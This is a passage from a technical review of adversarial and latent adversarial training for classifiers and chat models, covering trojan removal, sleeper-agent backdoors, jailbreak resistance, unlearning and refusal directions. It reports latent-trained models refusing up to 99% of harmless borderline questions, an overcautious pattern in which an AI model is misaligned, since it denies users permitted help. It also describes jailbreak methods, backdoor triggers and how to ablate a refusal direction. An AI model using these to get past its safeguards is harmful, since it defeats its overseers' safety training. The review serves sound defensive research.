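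Performance hardly changed as the perturbation radius grew. Kitada and Iyatomi took this as a sign of robustness, but larger attention scores might also explain it, because they reduce the perturbation's effect. With scores of 2 and 0, the first of two words gets 88% of the weight, and a perturbation of length 1 can reduce that to 64%. With scores of 10 and 0, the same perturbation leaves it above 99.9%. Larger scores would also concentrate attention on a few words, and Kitada and Iyatomi did observe this concentration. In *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), they extended the method to unlabelled text.

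### Testing against word swaps

Altinisik and colleagues compared three families of training on a small BERT model. Data augmentation adds rewritten texts before training starts. Input-space training searches for harmful word swaps during training. For embedding-space training, they used either PGD or a smoothness penalty, with three steps and an L2 radius of 0.003. They then tested each model against four attacks that replace words to change its answer. The table gives the attacks' average success rate, so lower is better. MR is another set of film reviews, and the Yelp column gives results for the IMDB models on a different kind of review.

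| Training | IMDB accuracy | Yelp accuracy | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 63.8% | 62.0% | 79 |
| Augmentation, masked words refilled | 93.5% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 113 |
| Augmentation, translation and back | 93.4% | 91.5% | 41.6% | 56.5% | 211 |
| Word swaps, A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 59.5% | 56.1% | 1,601 |
| Word swaps, A2T with language model | 92.7% | 89.2% | 49.2% | 57.2% | 1,494 |
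| Word swaps, BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 90.0% | 52.6% | 56.1% | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 93.2% | 92.1% | 71.4% | 61.5% | 163 |
| Embeddings, PGD | 93.8% | 92.1% | 66.2% | 60.5% | 158 |

PGD on the embeddings gave the highest accuracy, 0.3 points above ordinary training on IMDB and 1.3 points above it on MR. But on IMDB both embedding methods made the attacks more successful. Training on word swaps made the attacks less successful, but it lowered accuracy somewhat and took up to twenty times as long. Translating the reviews into another language and back worked best on IMDB and took a fraction of that time. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the length of the reviews, which allows more varied translations.

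On IMDB, PGD training reduced the success rate of the A2T attack from 59.5% to 43.0% but increased that of TextFooler from 80.6% to 94.7%, a difference hidden by the averages. A2T uses gradients to choose which words to replace, while TextFooler deletes words and measures how the classifier's score changes. This pattern would fit gradient masking, in which the vulnerable words are still there but are harder to find from the gradient. Gradient masking is only a suspicion, because the two attacks also choose their substitutes differently.

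### A larger radius

A year earlier, Li, Xu and colleagues (*Searching for an Effective Defender*, 2021) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about robustness. They compared ten existing defences for BERT with FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that removes the limit ε and takes more steps, up to 30, so the perturbation can grow larger. The figures under attack show accuracy, so higher is better. AG News is a set of news articles sorted by topic.

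| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Augmentation with attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++ beat every other defence in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB++ kept 41.8% accuracy and the best defence kept 49.5%.

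The perturbation radius explains part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues varied it for PGD training on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% at 0.01 to 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1. The 2022 comparison used a radius less than a third of the smallest of these. Perturbations that never come near another word's embedding can make a classifier's predictions more stable without making it robust to word substitutions.

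Radius cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary FreeLB, with its small radius, also nearly tripled accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. Li and colleagues let attackers change only 10% of the words in an IMDB review, try at most 50 substitutes per word, and make a limited number of queries to the model. A modest gain in margin can be enough to stop a search under these limits but not a longer one. Even with these limits, FreeLB++ misclassified more than half of the IMDB reviews under TextFooler.

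## One method tested on images and text: latent training against unforeseen failures, 2024

Most researchers who perturbed pixels, hidden features or word embeddings wanted better accuracy, or resistance to attacks they could run themselves. Between 2019 and 2022, several AI safety researchers proposed perturbing a model's internal states to guard against harmful behaviours whose triggers may be impossible to construct before the model is deployed. Casper and colleagues tested a version of this idea, called latent training, in 2024 on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. It usually did better than training on perturbed inputs or embeddings. The advantage was large in two of the image tests and about 1% in text classification, but latent training did worse in one test of the chat model.

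### Triggers that nobody can construct

Input-space adversarial training corrects only the failures that its attack finds. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until the prime factors of RSA-2048 appear in its input, and then behaves badly. Nobody had factored RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge, so no attack could put the factors into a training example. But someone might publish them years later, while the model is in use. A more ordinary trigger is the date, since all the training data was written before a certain day.

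Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation, such as "an input that contains X", instead of supplying a complete input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, counting honest mistakes as acceptable. Christiano wanted the adversary to easily find a description that exposes a bad model, and a good model to easily pass every description. These aims conflict because even a safe model would fail on a description like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone".

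Hubinger's solution is to weight each description α by how likely it is to come true:

risk ≈ max over α of P(α occurs in use) · P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

If a situation has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model would behave badly in it 90% of the time, the risk is the product, 0.0009. For the description under which every model would be judged unsafe, the probability of bad behavior is 1, but for a safe model the probability of the situation itself is close to zero. The hard part is estimating the probability of bad behavior in a situation that nobody can simulate. The overseer would have to understand the model's internal workings, and Hubinger concludes that the whole proposal depends on better tools for this.

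### Editing the hidden features directly

Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) replaced the descriptions with changes to the hidden features. An adversary called the Surgeon receives the model's input, its hidden features and the output it would give without any changes, then looks for a change to the features that makes the loss large. The Surgeon could follow the gradient, or try random changes and keep those that increase the loss. The model then trains on the altered features, treating the Surgeon's changes as constants.

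In the RSA-2048 example, some feature inside the model must detect the factors and trigger the bad behaviour. The Surgeon can activate that feature without having the factors. Training then penalises the resulting behaviour.

An unlimited Surgeon would always win, because it could make any language model write "kill" by pushing the last layer's features towards that word. Training against this would teach the model nothing about safety, so Jermyn suggests three limits: the Surgeon may not change the last few layers, may change only perhaps 10% of the features in a layer, and may change each of those only by a bounded amount.

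A reader of the proposal objected that the last limit, on how far each feature may change, might protect the switch. Suppose that the switch feature is 0 in normal use and 10 when the factors appear, and that the bad behaviour starts above 5. A Surgeon that may change each feature by at most 1 can't raise the switch past 5 directly. But if the switch adds up 100 earlier features, each with a weight of 0.1, then raising all of them by 1 raises the switch by 10, although this breaks the 10% limit if the layer has fewer than 1,000 features. A switch that depends on an exact calculation may be harder to reach, and finding the right small changes could be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones.

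Another reader asked whether training would merely hide the switch where the Surgeon couldn't find it. Jermyn accepted that this could happen, and also thought the method would have to start before a model learned to deceive its developers robustly, because it could not repair one that already had.

The main difficulty is that the Surgeon may create states that no input causes. A model that recognises threats needs features that represent them, and a large enough change to those features might make it write a threat even if no prompt would. Training would then correct a failure that doesn't exist, and might damage something useful. Limits tight enough to rule out such states may also rule out the state that the real trigger causes. Christiano's two conditions conflict in the same way for descriptions, but a description comes with a rough probability of occurring, and nobody knows how to assign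 a probability to a change in the hidden features.

### How much control the hidden features give

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much an attacker can control a language model's output by changing its features. The attack adds a vector to the features of the first few tokens, just after the embedding layer. An optimiser adjusts that vector for 300 steps until the model's most likely continuation exactly matches a string of randomly chosen tokens.

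Pythia is a family of open language models. On the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, changing the features of a single input token let an attacker dictate 24 output tokens in half of the attempts. The number was 128 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 105 for the one with 2.8 billion. It grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked, so an attacker who changed the features of eight tokens could dictate roughly eight times as much text.

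Replacing tokens is a far weaker attack than perturbing their features. On the smallest model, an attacker searching the whole vocabulary had to replace about eight tokens to force one output token. Fort attributes the difference to how much information the attacker controls. In that model, a token's features are 512 16-bit numbers, or 8,192 bits in total, while the choice of one token out of about 50,000 carries less than 16 bits. Per bit, the token attack was more effective, since it used about 8 bits to control one bit of output and the feature attack used about 22. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

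Placing up to 100 unaltered tokens between the attack and the output did not weaken the attack. With 2,000 tokens in between, it still controlled about eight output tokens.

Casper and colleagues cite Fort for the claim that hidden perturbations can set off a failure without the input that normally triggers it. The experiment supports this only in part. Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the output was a random string, so the attack created a behaviour rather than triggering a failure already in the model. The experiment is better evidence of the difficulty Jermyn described, that an unrestricted attack on the features can make a model write almost anything.

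### Planting failures and training without them

Casper described the goal in a talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, as shrinking the gap between the failures that developers find and the ones they don't, and estimating how large that gap is. A failure that nobody has foreseen is hard to use in an experiment. Casper and colleagues therefore planted trojans themselves and kept them out of the training that was supposed to remove them:

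1. Fine-tune a model on poisoned data until it has learned eight trojans. (The journal version that Casper and colleagues published in 2025 calls them backdoors.)
2. Fine-tune it further on clean data while perturbing either the input, a hidden layer adversarially, or the same hidden layer at random.
3. Repeat this with several perturbation radii, and save checkpoints (copies of the model) along the way.
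4. Test each checkpoint on clean data, on kinds of attack that were absent from training, and on the trojans.

For the language models, input training perturbs the word embeddings. PGD generates all the adversarial perturbations solely to raise the loss on clean examples, without any information about the trojans. The random perturbations have the same norm as the latent adversarial ones, so a difference in their results comes from the direction of the perturbation.

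This problem is easier than the one Jermyn worried about, because the model does not actively hide a planted trojan. Latent training still begins after the trojans are in place, which Jermyn considered too late for a deceptive model.

### Keeping the attack in a sensible region

After each attack, Casper and colleagues clipped the features to the smallest and largest values that any neuron took in the unperturbed batch. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, the second can still reach 10, a hundred times its usual maximum, because all neurons share the same limits. The clipping also allows combinations of ordinary values that no input produces.

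The normalised distance, which allows for features that vary by different amounts, multiplies each entry of the perturbation by σ, the standard deviation of that feature within the batch:

h becomes h + σ · δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If δ is 0.5 for two features with standard deviations (σ) of 2 and 0.02, they move by 1 and 0.01. A minimum value for σ ensures that features that hardly vary are still perturbed. Because σ grows with the features, enlarging them doesn't weaken the attack, which is also true of the similar scaling that You and colleagues used.

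The normalisation made no clear difference in any of the three tasks, and the main results combine runs with and without it. Uneven scales may matter less in a short fine-tuning run than in training from scratch, when a network has more time to enlarge its features. The effect may also have been too small to detect among runs that differed in radius and length.

### Comparing frontiers

Training for robustness usually reduces clean accuracy, and users differ in how much of a reduction they would accept. Casper and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of checkpoints. A checkpoint is on its set's Pareto frontier if no other checkpoint in the set is at least as good on both robustness and clean accuracy and better on one. They summarize each set by the area under its frontier.

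An invented example shows how it works. The numbers are changes from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Input | −1 | +2 |
| B | Input | −3 | +3 |
| C | Input | −4 | +1 |
| D | Latent | 0 | +2 |
| E | Latent | −2 | +4 |

A beats C on both measures, so the input frontier consists of A and B. The latent frontier consists of D and E. Measured from a clean change of −5 and a robust change of 0, the area is 10 for input training and 16 for latent training, a gain of 60%.

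That percentage is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. If every change in the example were a tenth as large, with the starting corner moved to match, the gain would still be 60%, although the models would differ by only a fraction of a point. The percentage also depends on the choice of corner. Starting the area at a robust change of −10 gives areas of 50 and 66 for the same five checkpoints, which reduces the gain to 32%.

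A frontier also keeps only the best checkpoints, so a method with erratic results can have an excellent frontier if a few of its many runs turn out well. Casper and colleagues report that latent training was less predictable than input training and took more effort to configure. Researchers can use the trojan tests to identify the good runs in an experiment, but a developer facing an unknown trojan has no such test and must choose a radius and a stopping point some other way.

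The table shows the results of all the experiments. The percentages are how much more latent training improved the area under the frontier than input or embedding training did. For the chat model, Casper and colleagues compared the frontiers without giving percentages.

| Model | Perturbed layer | Test | Latent training compared with input or embedding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | After the last convolutions | 18 held-out attacks | 68% greater gain |
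| ResNet-50 | After the last convolutions | Patch trojans | 68% greater gain |
| ResNet-50 | After the last convolutions | Natural-feature trojans | 1.5% greater gain |
| DeBERTa | 3 of 24 | Human-written attacks | 1.1% greater gain |
| DeBERTa | 3 of 24 | Trojans | 1.0% greater gain |
| Llama 2, Anthropic data | 4 of 32 | Undesirable text | About equal |
| Llama 2, Anthropic data | 4 of 32 | Trojans | Better |
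| Llama 2, BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | Undesirable text | Better |
| Llama 2, BeaverTails data | 4 of 32 | Trojans | Worse |

### Image classification

The image classifier was a ResNet-50, a network of 50 layers, fine-tuned on ImageNet. Four of its trojans used a 64-by-64-pixel patch as their trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that some pictures already contain. Each trigger led to a wrong label chosen at random. The classifier was then trained for one epoch on clean data, with one of the three kinds of perturbation.

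For the held-out attacks, Casper and colleagues used a collection of 20 image attacks that other researchers published in 2019. They left out FGSM and PGD because these resemble the attacks used in input training. On all three tests, every checkpoint on the frontier came from latent training rather than input training or random perturbation.

The natural-feature trojans stand out because latent training had almost no advantage on them. This may be because clean ImageNet pictures contain the natural features with the right labels, so ordinary training can unlearn these trojans without perturbations. Clean pictures never contain the patch, so perturbations can help more with removing patch trojans.

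The 68% gain on held-out attacks partly reflects a poor baseline. Most checkpoints from most input-training runs were less robust to these attacks than the model was before training. The researchers who assembled the attacks had found that this kind of training could improve robustness to them. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, since some of their own runs did improve. But their results show that training against small pixel changes can weaken a classifier against larger or differently shaped ones, a serious drawback if the aim is to prepare for unforeseen attacks.

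### Text classification

Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large, a BERT-type transformer, to detect descriptions of people being injured, using data that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had built to study classifiers for high-stakes uses. They measured its performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen text describing an injury a higher score than a randomly chosen text that does not.

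The eight trojans were complete sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Four described deaths, injuries or attacks and were labelled harmless, and four described happy outcomes and were labelled injurious. These trojans have no trigger that could appear in other texts, so removing one means overwriting a single memorised sentence. This makes the test much narrower than the patch test for images.

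The held-out attacks were texts that people had written to fool an injury classifier. Latent training had an advantage among the checkpoints that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly. Elsewhere on the frontier, embedding training or random perturbation sometimes did as well or better.

The gains of 1.1% and 1.0% are too small to mean much, partly because of how Casper and colleagues chose the layer. They repeated the experiment for different layers, with three runs each, and set the radius to a fixed fraction of the size of each layer's features to make the comparison fair. Layer 3 did best on clean performance and robustness to the human-written attacks. They therefore used the same attacks to help choose the layer and to evaluate it, which gave latent training an advantage over embedding training, whose layer was fixed.

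The embeddings are also only a few layers before layer 3, in the same stream of features, so a large difference between embedding training and latent training would be surprising. In the image experiment, by contrast, input training changed the pixels and latent training changed features dozens of layers later.

### Text generation

The third model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, to imitate a model that has picked up harmful material from the web. They also planted eight trojans, each in 25 desirable examples. Each trojan's trigger was a word from the radio alphabet, such as "alpha" or "bravo", and its response was a particular nonsensical sentence. The final stage used 10,000 desirable texts.

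The researchers ran the experiment twice, on different datasets. One, from the AI company Anthropic, contains pairs of replies labelled with the one people preferred. The other, BeaverTails, contains answers labelled harmless or harmful. The attack changed the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. Changing the queries, keys and values instead, which a layer uses to compute its attention, consistently gave worse results.

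Success meant that the loss rose on undesirable text and stayed low on desirable text. On the Anthropic data, all three methods showed roughly the same trade-off between the two, because preferred and rejected replies are so similar that a model can hardly forget one kind and keep the other. The two kinds of text differ more in BeaverTails, and there latent training made the model forget harmful answers with less damage to its performance on desirable text than embedding training did.

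Both runs used the same eight trojans, but latent training removed them better than embedding training did with the Anthropic data and worse with BeaverTails. Casper and colleagues call the BeaverTails result the only case in which embedding training was broadly better, and they offer no explanation. Because the two results are opposite, they give no reason to expect either method to do better on a third dataset.

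One problem may be that the attack aims only to raise the loss on desirable text, and a language model can go wrong in countless ways. Reviving one particular nonsensical sentence is only one of them, and probably not the most effective. A patch trojan makes an image classifier output one of only a thousand labels, so an attack that pushes the features towards wrong labels is more likely to find it.

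A trojan can also remain in a model after the loss on it rises. If the average loss per token is 0.5, the model still gives the next token of the trojan's sentence a typical probability of 61%, and would probably write the whole sentence when the trigger appears. The experiment did not measure how often this happened, and it did not include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chat model's safety training.

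### Trojans that became stronger

In some Llama runs, the loss on the trojans fell during clean training, so the training entrenched the behaviour it was supposed to remove. This happened on both datasets with latent training, embedding training and random perturbation, for certain settings and stopping times. Casper and colleagues compare it with other researchers' 2024 finding that adversarial training had entrenched a trojan in another language model.

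Random perturbation had the same effect, so the effect doesn't require an adversarial attack. Plain fine-tuning on desirable text might be enough to cause it, because the trojans had been planted in desirable examples and more training on similar text could strengthen whatever the model had learned from them. A run without perturbation would have tested this, but the experiment compared only the three kinds of perturbation.

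A developer could not detect the change from clean data, because the loss on desirable text can look normal whether a trojan is fading or growing stronger. Latent training therefore does not necessarily make a model safer, and Casper and colleagues warn of a false sense of security.

### Late in the image network, early in the transformers

The best layer came at the end of the convolutions in the ResNet-50, but only an eighth of the way through the two transformers.

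Only an average over positions and a single weighted sum follow the chosen layer of the ResNet-50. Jermyn had wanted to keep the Surgeon away from this part of a model. An attack there can only push the final features towards another label, not trigger a mechanism in a later layer, so training against it amounts to requiring a larger margin between labels. The large gains on images may therefore have little to do with hidden mechanisms, since a larger margin would help against many kinds of altered picture, including those with a patch that pulls the features towards a wrong label.

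In the transformers, a perturbation at layer 3 or 4 passes through most of the network before it affects the output, which is closer to what Jermyn had in mind. The gains in these models were small or inconsistent.

This pattern doesn't establish a rule for images and text. The experiments used one convolutional network for images and two transformers for text, so the type of network could also explain the pattern. The purpose of training matters too, since SLAT, which trains image classifiers from scratch, failed when it perturbed only late layers. Casper and colleagues state that latent training is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that the perturbation radius is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Developers have to find both settings again for each new model.

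They suggested that future attacks should aim at specific harmful outputs. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, a follow-up on chat models, adopted this suggestion on the grounds that untargeted attacks don't use what developers already know about particular failures.

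## Targeted attacks on the hidden states of chat models, 2024 to 2026

An untargeted attack on a chat model may succeed just by making it write nonsense, and training against the attack then does little to prevent harmful replies, such as instructions for making weapons. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack instead. An inner loop searches for a perturbation of the residual stream that makes a particular unwanted answer likely, and an outer loop trains the model to give the wanted answer despite the perturbation.

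Models trained against targeted attacks on their hidden states resisted jailbreaks and trojans much better than models with ordinary safety training. Later tests revealed problems the original experiments had missed. One model trained this way refused almost every borderline question, and the training improved unlearning on one model but worsened it on another.

### The two loops

Each training example has a prompt, a wanted answer c and an unwanted answer r. If the prompt is a harmful request, c is a refusal and r is a reply that complies. Let P(c) and P(r) be the probabilities of these answers while a perturbation δ acts on the hidden features. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and solves

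minimise over δ: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

The outer loop keeps δ fixed and solves the same problem with the two answers exchanged:

minimise over θ: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

An invented example with only three possible replies shows what the target adds.

| Hidden features | Refusal | Harmful reply | Nonsense | Inner loss | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 90% | 1% | 9% | 6.91 | 0.12 |
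| Untargeted attack | 9% | 1% | 90% | 4.70 | 2.42 |
| Targeted attack | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.73 | 2.53 |

Without a perturbation, the outer loss is almost zero, so ordinary refusal training has little left to correct. Targeted and untargeted attacks raise this loss about equally, but the untargeted attack doesn't make the harmful reply any more likely, and nearly all of the correction goes into making nonsense replies less likely.

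Sheshadri and colleagues searched with PGD and limited the L2 norm of the perturbation separately at each layer. They perturbed only the prompt tokens' features, because the two loops use different answers. Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network, such as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. They chose the radius by trying several values. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) attacked the same four layers and the word embeddings with a radius of 6. For each batch they took 16 PGD steps and then updated the weights four times.

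These two losses do not stop a model from refusing everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues added a third term, computed on harmless conversations without perturbation. For the Llama 2 chat model, this was the ordinary loss on good replies. For Llama 3, it was the KL divergence from the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model, which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

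The baseline, refusal training, uses the outer loss without perturbation. The full method adds attacks on the word embeddings and the four hidden layers. The table gives the success rates of six kinds of attack on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, then the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
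| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search for added text (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Gradient search for added text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Many example exchanges, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

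The full method took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. On Llama 2, the researchers also compared it with R2D2, which trains on real prompts found by gradient search. Because the latent method searches over continuous features instead of tokens, it needed over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2, and it did as well or better on all but one measure.

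The benefit of also attacking the hidden layers is less clear. On Llama 2, training with attacks on the embeddings alone reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0% and of GCG to 1.9%, so adding the hidden layers could lower either rate by only a few more points. Adding them gave the best average robustness, but it lowered the quality score for ordinary conversation from 0.622 to 0.586. The Llama 3 experiment did not include training with attacks on the embeddings alone for comparison.

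The model trained with an untargeted attack lost less general ability than the one trained with a targeted attack. It was about as robust, or slightly less so, against most of the jailbreaks, but much less robust when the attacker supplied the start of the reply or used GCG.

All these success rates depend heavily on the model that grades the replies. For the original Llama 3, one automatic grader counted 8.9% of PAIR attacks as successful and another counted 54.0%. The training methods ranked similarly under both graders, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentages.

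### Trojans without their triggers

For the second test, Sheshadri and colleagues took five chat models that other researchers had poisoned for a competition. Each complies with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies, here the harmless one. The latent version first perturbs the hidden features so that the model prefers the harmful reply. Both versions use only a general collection of harmful text, not the trigger or the poisoned model's own harmful replies.

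A separate model scored how safe the replies were, with higher scores for safer ones. The table shows three of the five trojans.

| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attack | The same, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone barely weakened one of these trojans, and it strengthened one of the two that the table omits. Adding the latent attack greatly weakened all five and usually lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, though accuracy fell by 2.3 points in one run that also trained on guessed triggers. The triggers still lowered the safety scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points.

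This is much better than the mixed results Casper and colleagues got with an untargeted attack. But developers can use the targeted attack only if they have a rough idea of what the trojan does. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that ordinary safety training fails to remove. The experiment supports this only for behaviours that resemble the harmful text in the training set. It also didn't include attacks on the embeddings alone, so the success may not depend on attacking hidden layers.

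### Unlearning that fine-tuning undoes

Unlearning means training a model to lose knowledge of a chosen subject. Sheshadri and colleagues began with the Harry Potter books. In the inner loop, the perturbation makes the original text more likely, and in the outer loop the model learns to continue with generic text instead. When given a plot summary, Llama 2 trained this way scored 0.039 on a measure of familiarity with the books, compared with 0.116 after the same training without perturbations. Its MMLU accuracy was also lower, at 43.9% compared with 45.6%.

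They also tried a different way of choosing the radius, measuring the perturbation relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. The loss of general ability disappeared, but so did most of the benefit, and familiarity after a summary was 0.119. That run also restricted which weights could change, so the new measure may not have caused these results.

A harder test used multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity that could help an attacker. Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Training that lowered the probability of biology texts reduced its accuracy to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks to that training reduced it to 26.9%. The researchers then retrained each model up to 20 times on one batch of two texts. Accuracy rose to 63.0% for the model trained without latent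 attacks and 55.4% for the model trained with them, so latent training slowed the return of the knowledge, but most of it still came back.

They also added latent attacks to RMU, a method that pushes a model's hidden features towards a random vector when it processes dangerous text. After retraining, biology accuracy was 43.0% with latent attacks and 50.3% without. The standard errors over three runs were 7.4 and 5.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

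Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, repeated the comparison on Llama 3. They are not fully independent, since several of them had worked on the 2024 paper. Their score rewards lost knowledge and deducts lost ability:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 0.25)

This gives (0.44 − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84 for RMU and (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.73 for RMU with latent training. The latent-trained model was also more vulnerable to attack. The best attack that altered weights or hidden features raised its biology accuracy to 64%, compared with 57% for plain RMU. The original Llama 3 scored 70%.

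The later result shows that the benefit depends on the set-up, even when researchers who helped develop the method apply it. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two papers used different models and training data. Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods they tested. Someone who can download a model's weights can therefore recover much of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

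### Refusing too much

In the 2024 jailbreak experiment, the latent-trained Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Two years later, Merzouk and colleagues applied targeted latent training to Qwen3-8B and tested it on 1,000 harmless questions chosen because safety-trained models often refuse them. The original model refused 53%, and the latent-trained one refused 99%. The two tests used different models and training settings, but the harder questions in the second exposed excessive refusal that MMLU can't detect, because a model can refuse every delicate question and still answer exam questions correctly.

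Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, also retrained four models with the 2024 method and compared the results with those of a defence that leaves the weights unchanged and shifts selected features while the model runs. On Llama 3.1 the two defences were about equally safe, but latent training did markedly more damage to general ability, which here included following instructions and writing fluently. Latent training made the other three models safer than the other defence could. It used about twice as much training data, and its strength is fixed once training ends, whereas an operator can adjust the strength of the other defence.

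Merzouk and colleagues looked for a gentler training signal. They dropped harmful requests altogether and used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, all describing undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The perturbation pushes the model to agree with each statement, and training teaches it to disagree. They add no term to preserve ability and train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. (*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) likewise proposes low-rank latent training as a lighter alternative to updating all the weights.)

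Thirty training steps, which took minutes on one GPU, cut the success rate of plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B to nearly zero. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The model refused 66% of the borderline questions, 13 points more than the original model but far below 99%. The standard method had used 4,947 harmful prompts, 75 times as many examples.

The proposed explanation is that disagreeing with bad traits and refusing harmful requests share some internal structure. The control experiments only partly support this. Training on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or statements about unrelated traits could also make attacks fail, but only with severe damage to general ability. The content of the statements therefore seems to affect how much general ability the model loses in becoming robust more than whether it becomes robust.

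The perturbation itself does contribute. Attacks succeeded less often as the radius grew, with most of the improvement below a radius of 1. When Merzouk and colleagues attacked one layer at a time on this task, the middle layers (8 to 16) worked best, while the embeddings and the last layers were markedly less effective.

### Signs of gradient masking

In some chat-model results, attacks that use gradients do worse than attacks that don't, which is a known sign of gradient masking. On the original Llama 3, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded about twice as often as PAIR, which uses no gradients. After latent training, GCG succeeded less than a third as often as PAIR. Plain refusal training caused the same reversal, though, so latent perturbations can't fully explain it.

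After Mistral-7B had eight steps of personality training, plain harmful requests succeeded 33% of the time, but adding text found by GCG cut this to 3%. Before training, the rates were 79% and 78%. The trained model may classify the added text as suspicious. Since plain requests worked better than the attack, GCG did not find the worst case, and the 3% rate doesn't show how often a better search would succeed.

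*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that gradient-based attacks fail against RMU because the method causes the attacker to miscalculate which tokens to substitute. This failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, and the fine-tuning results suggest that much of it remains.

A related defence, circuit breakers, trains a model so that its hidden features for harmful content no longer resemble the original ones. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that outside testers got past this defence with hand-written prompts, and concludes that the first evaluation may have overestimated its robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues also found by hand some phrasings of requests that still worked on their latent-trained Llama 3.

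### The direction that represents refusal

Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal largely along a single direction in the residual stream. An attacker with access to the hidden features can find it by subtracting the average features for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the attacker replaces the features x at every layer and token with

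x − (r · x) r

This removes the component of the features along r and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if r is (1, 0), the features (3, 4) become (0, 4).

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested whether latent training spreads refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to remove. They applied Casper and colleagues' untargeted method at layer 4 of Llama 2 and attacked each model with its own refusal direction. The table also shows how much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts lies along its two main directions.

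| Training | Main direction | Next direction | Harmful requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embeddings perturbed | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Hidden layer perturbed | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

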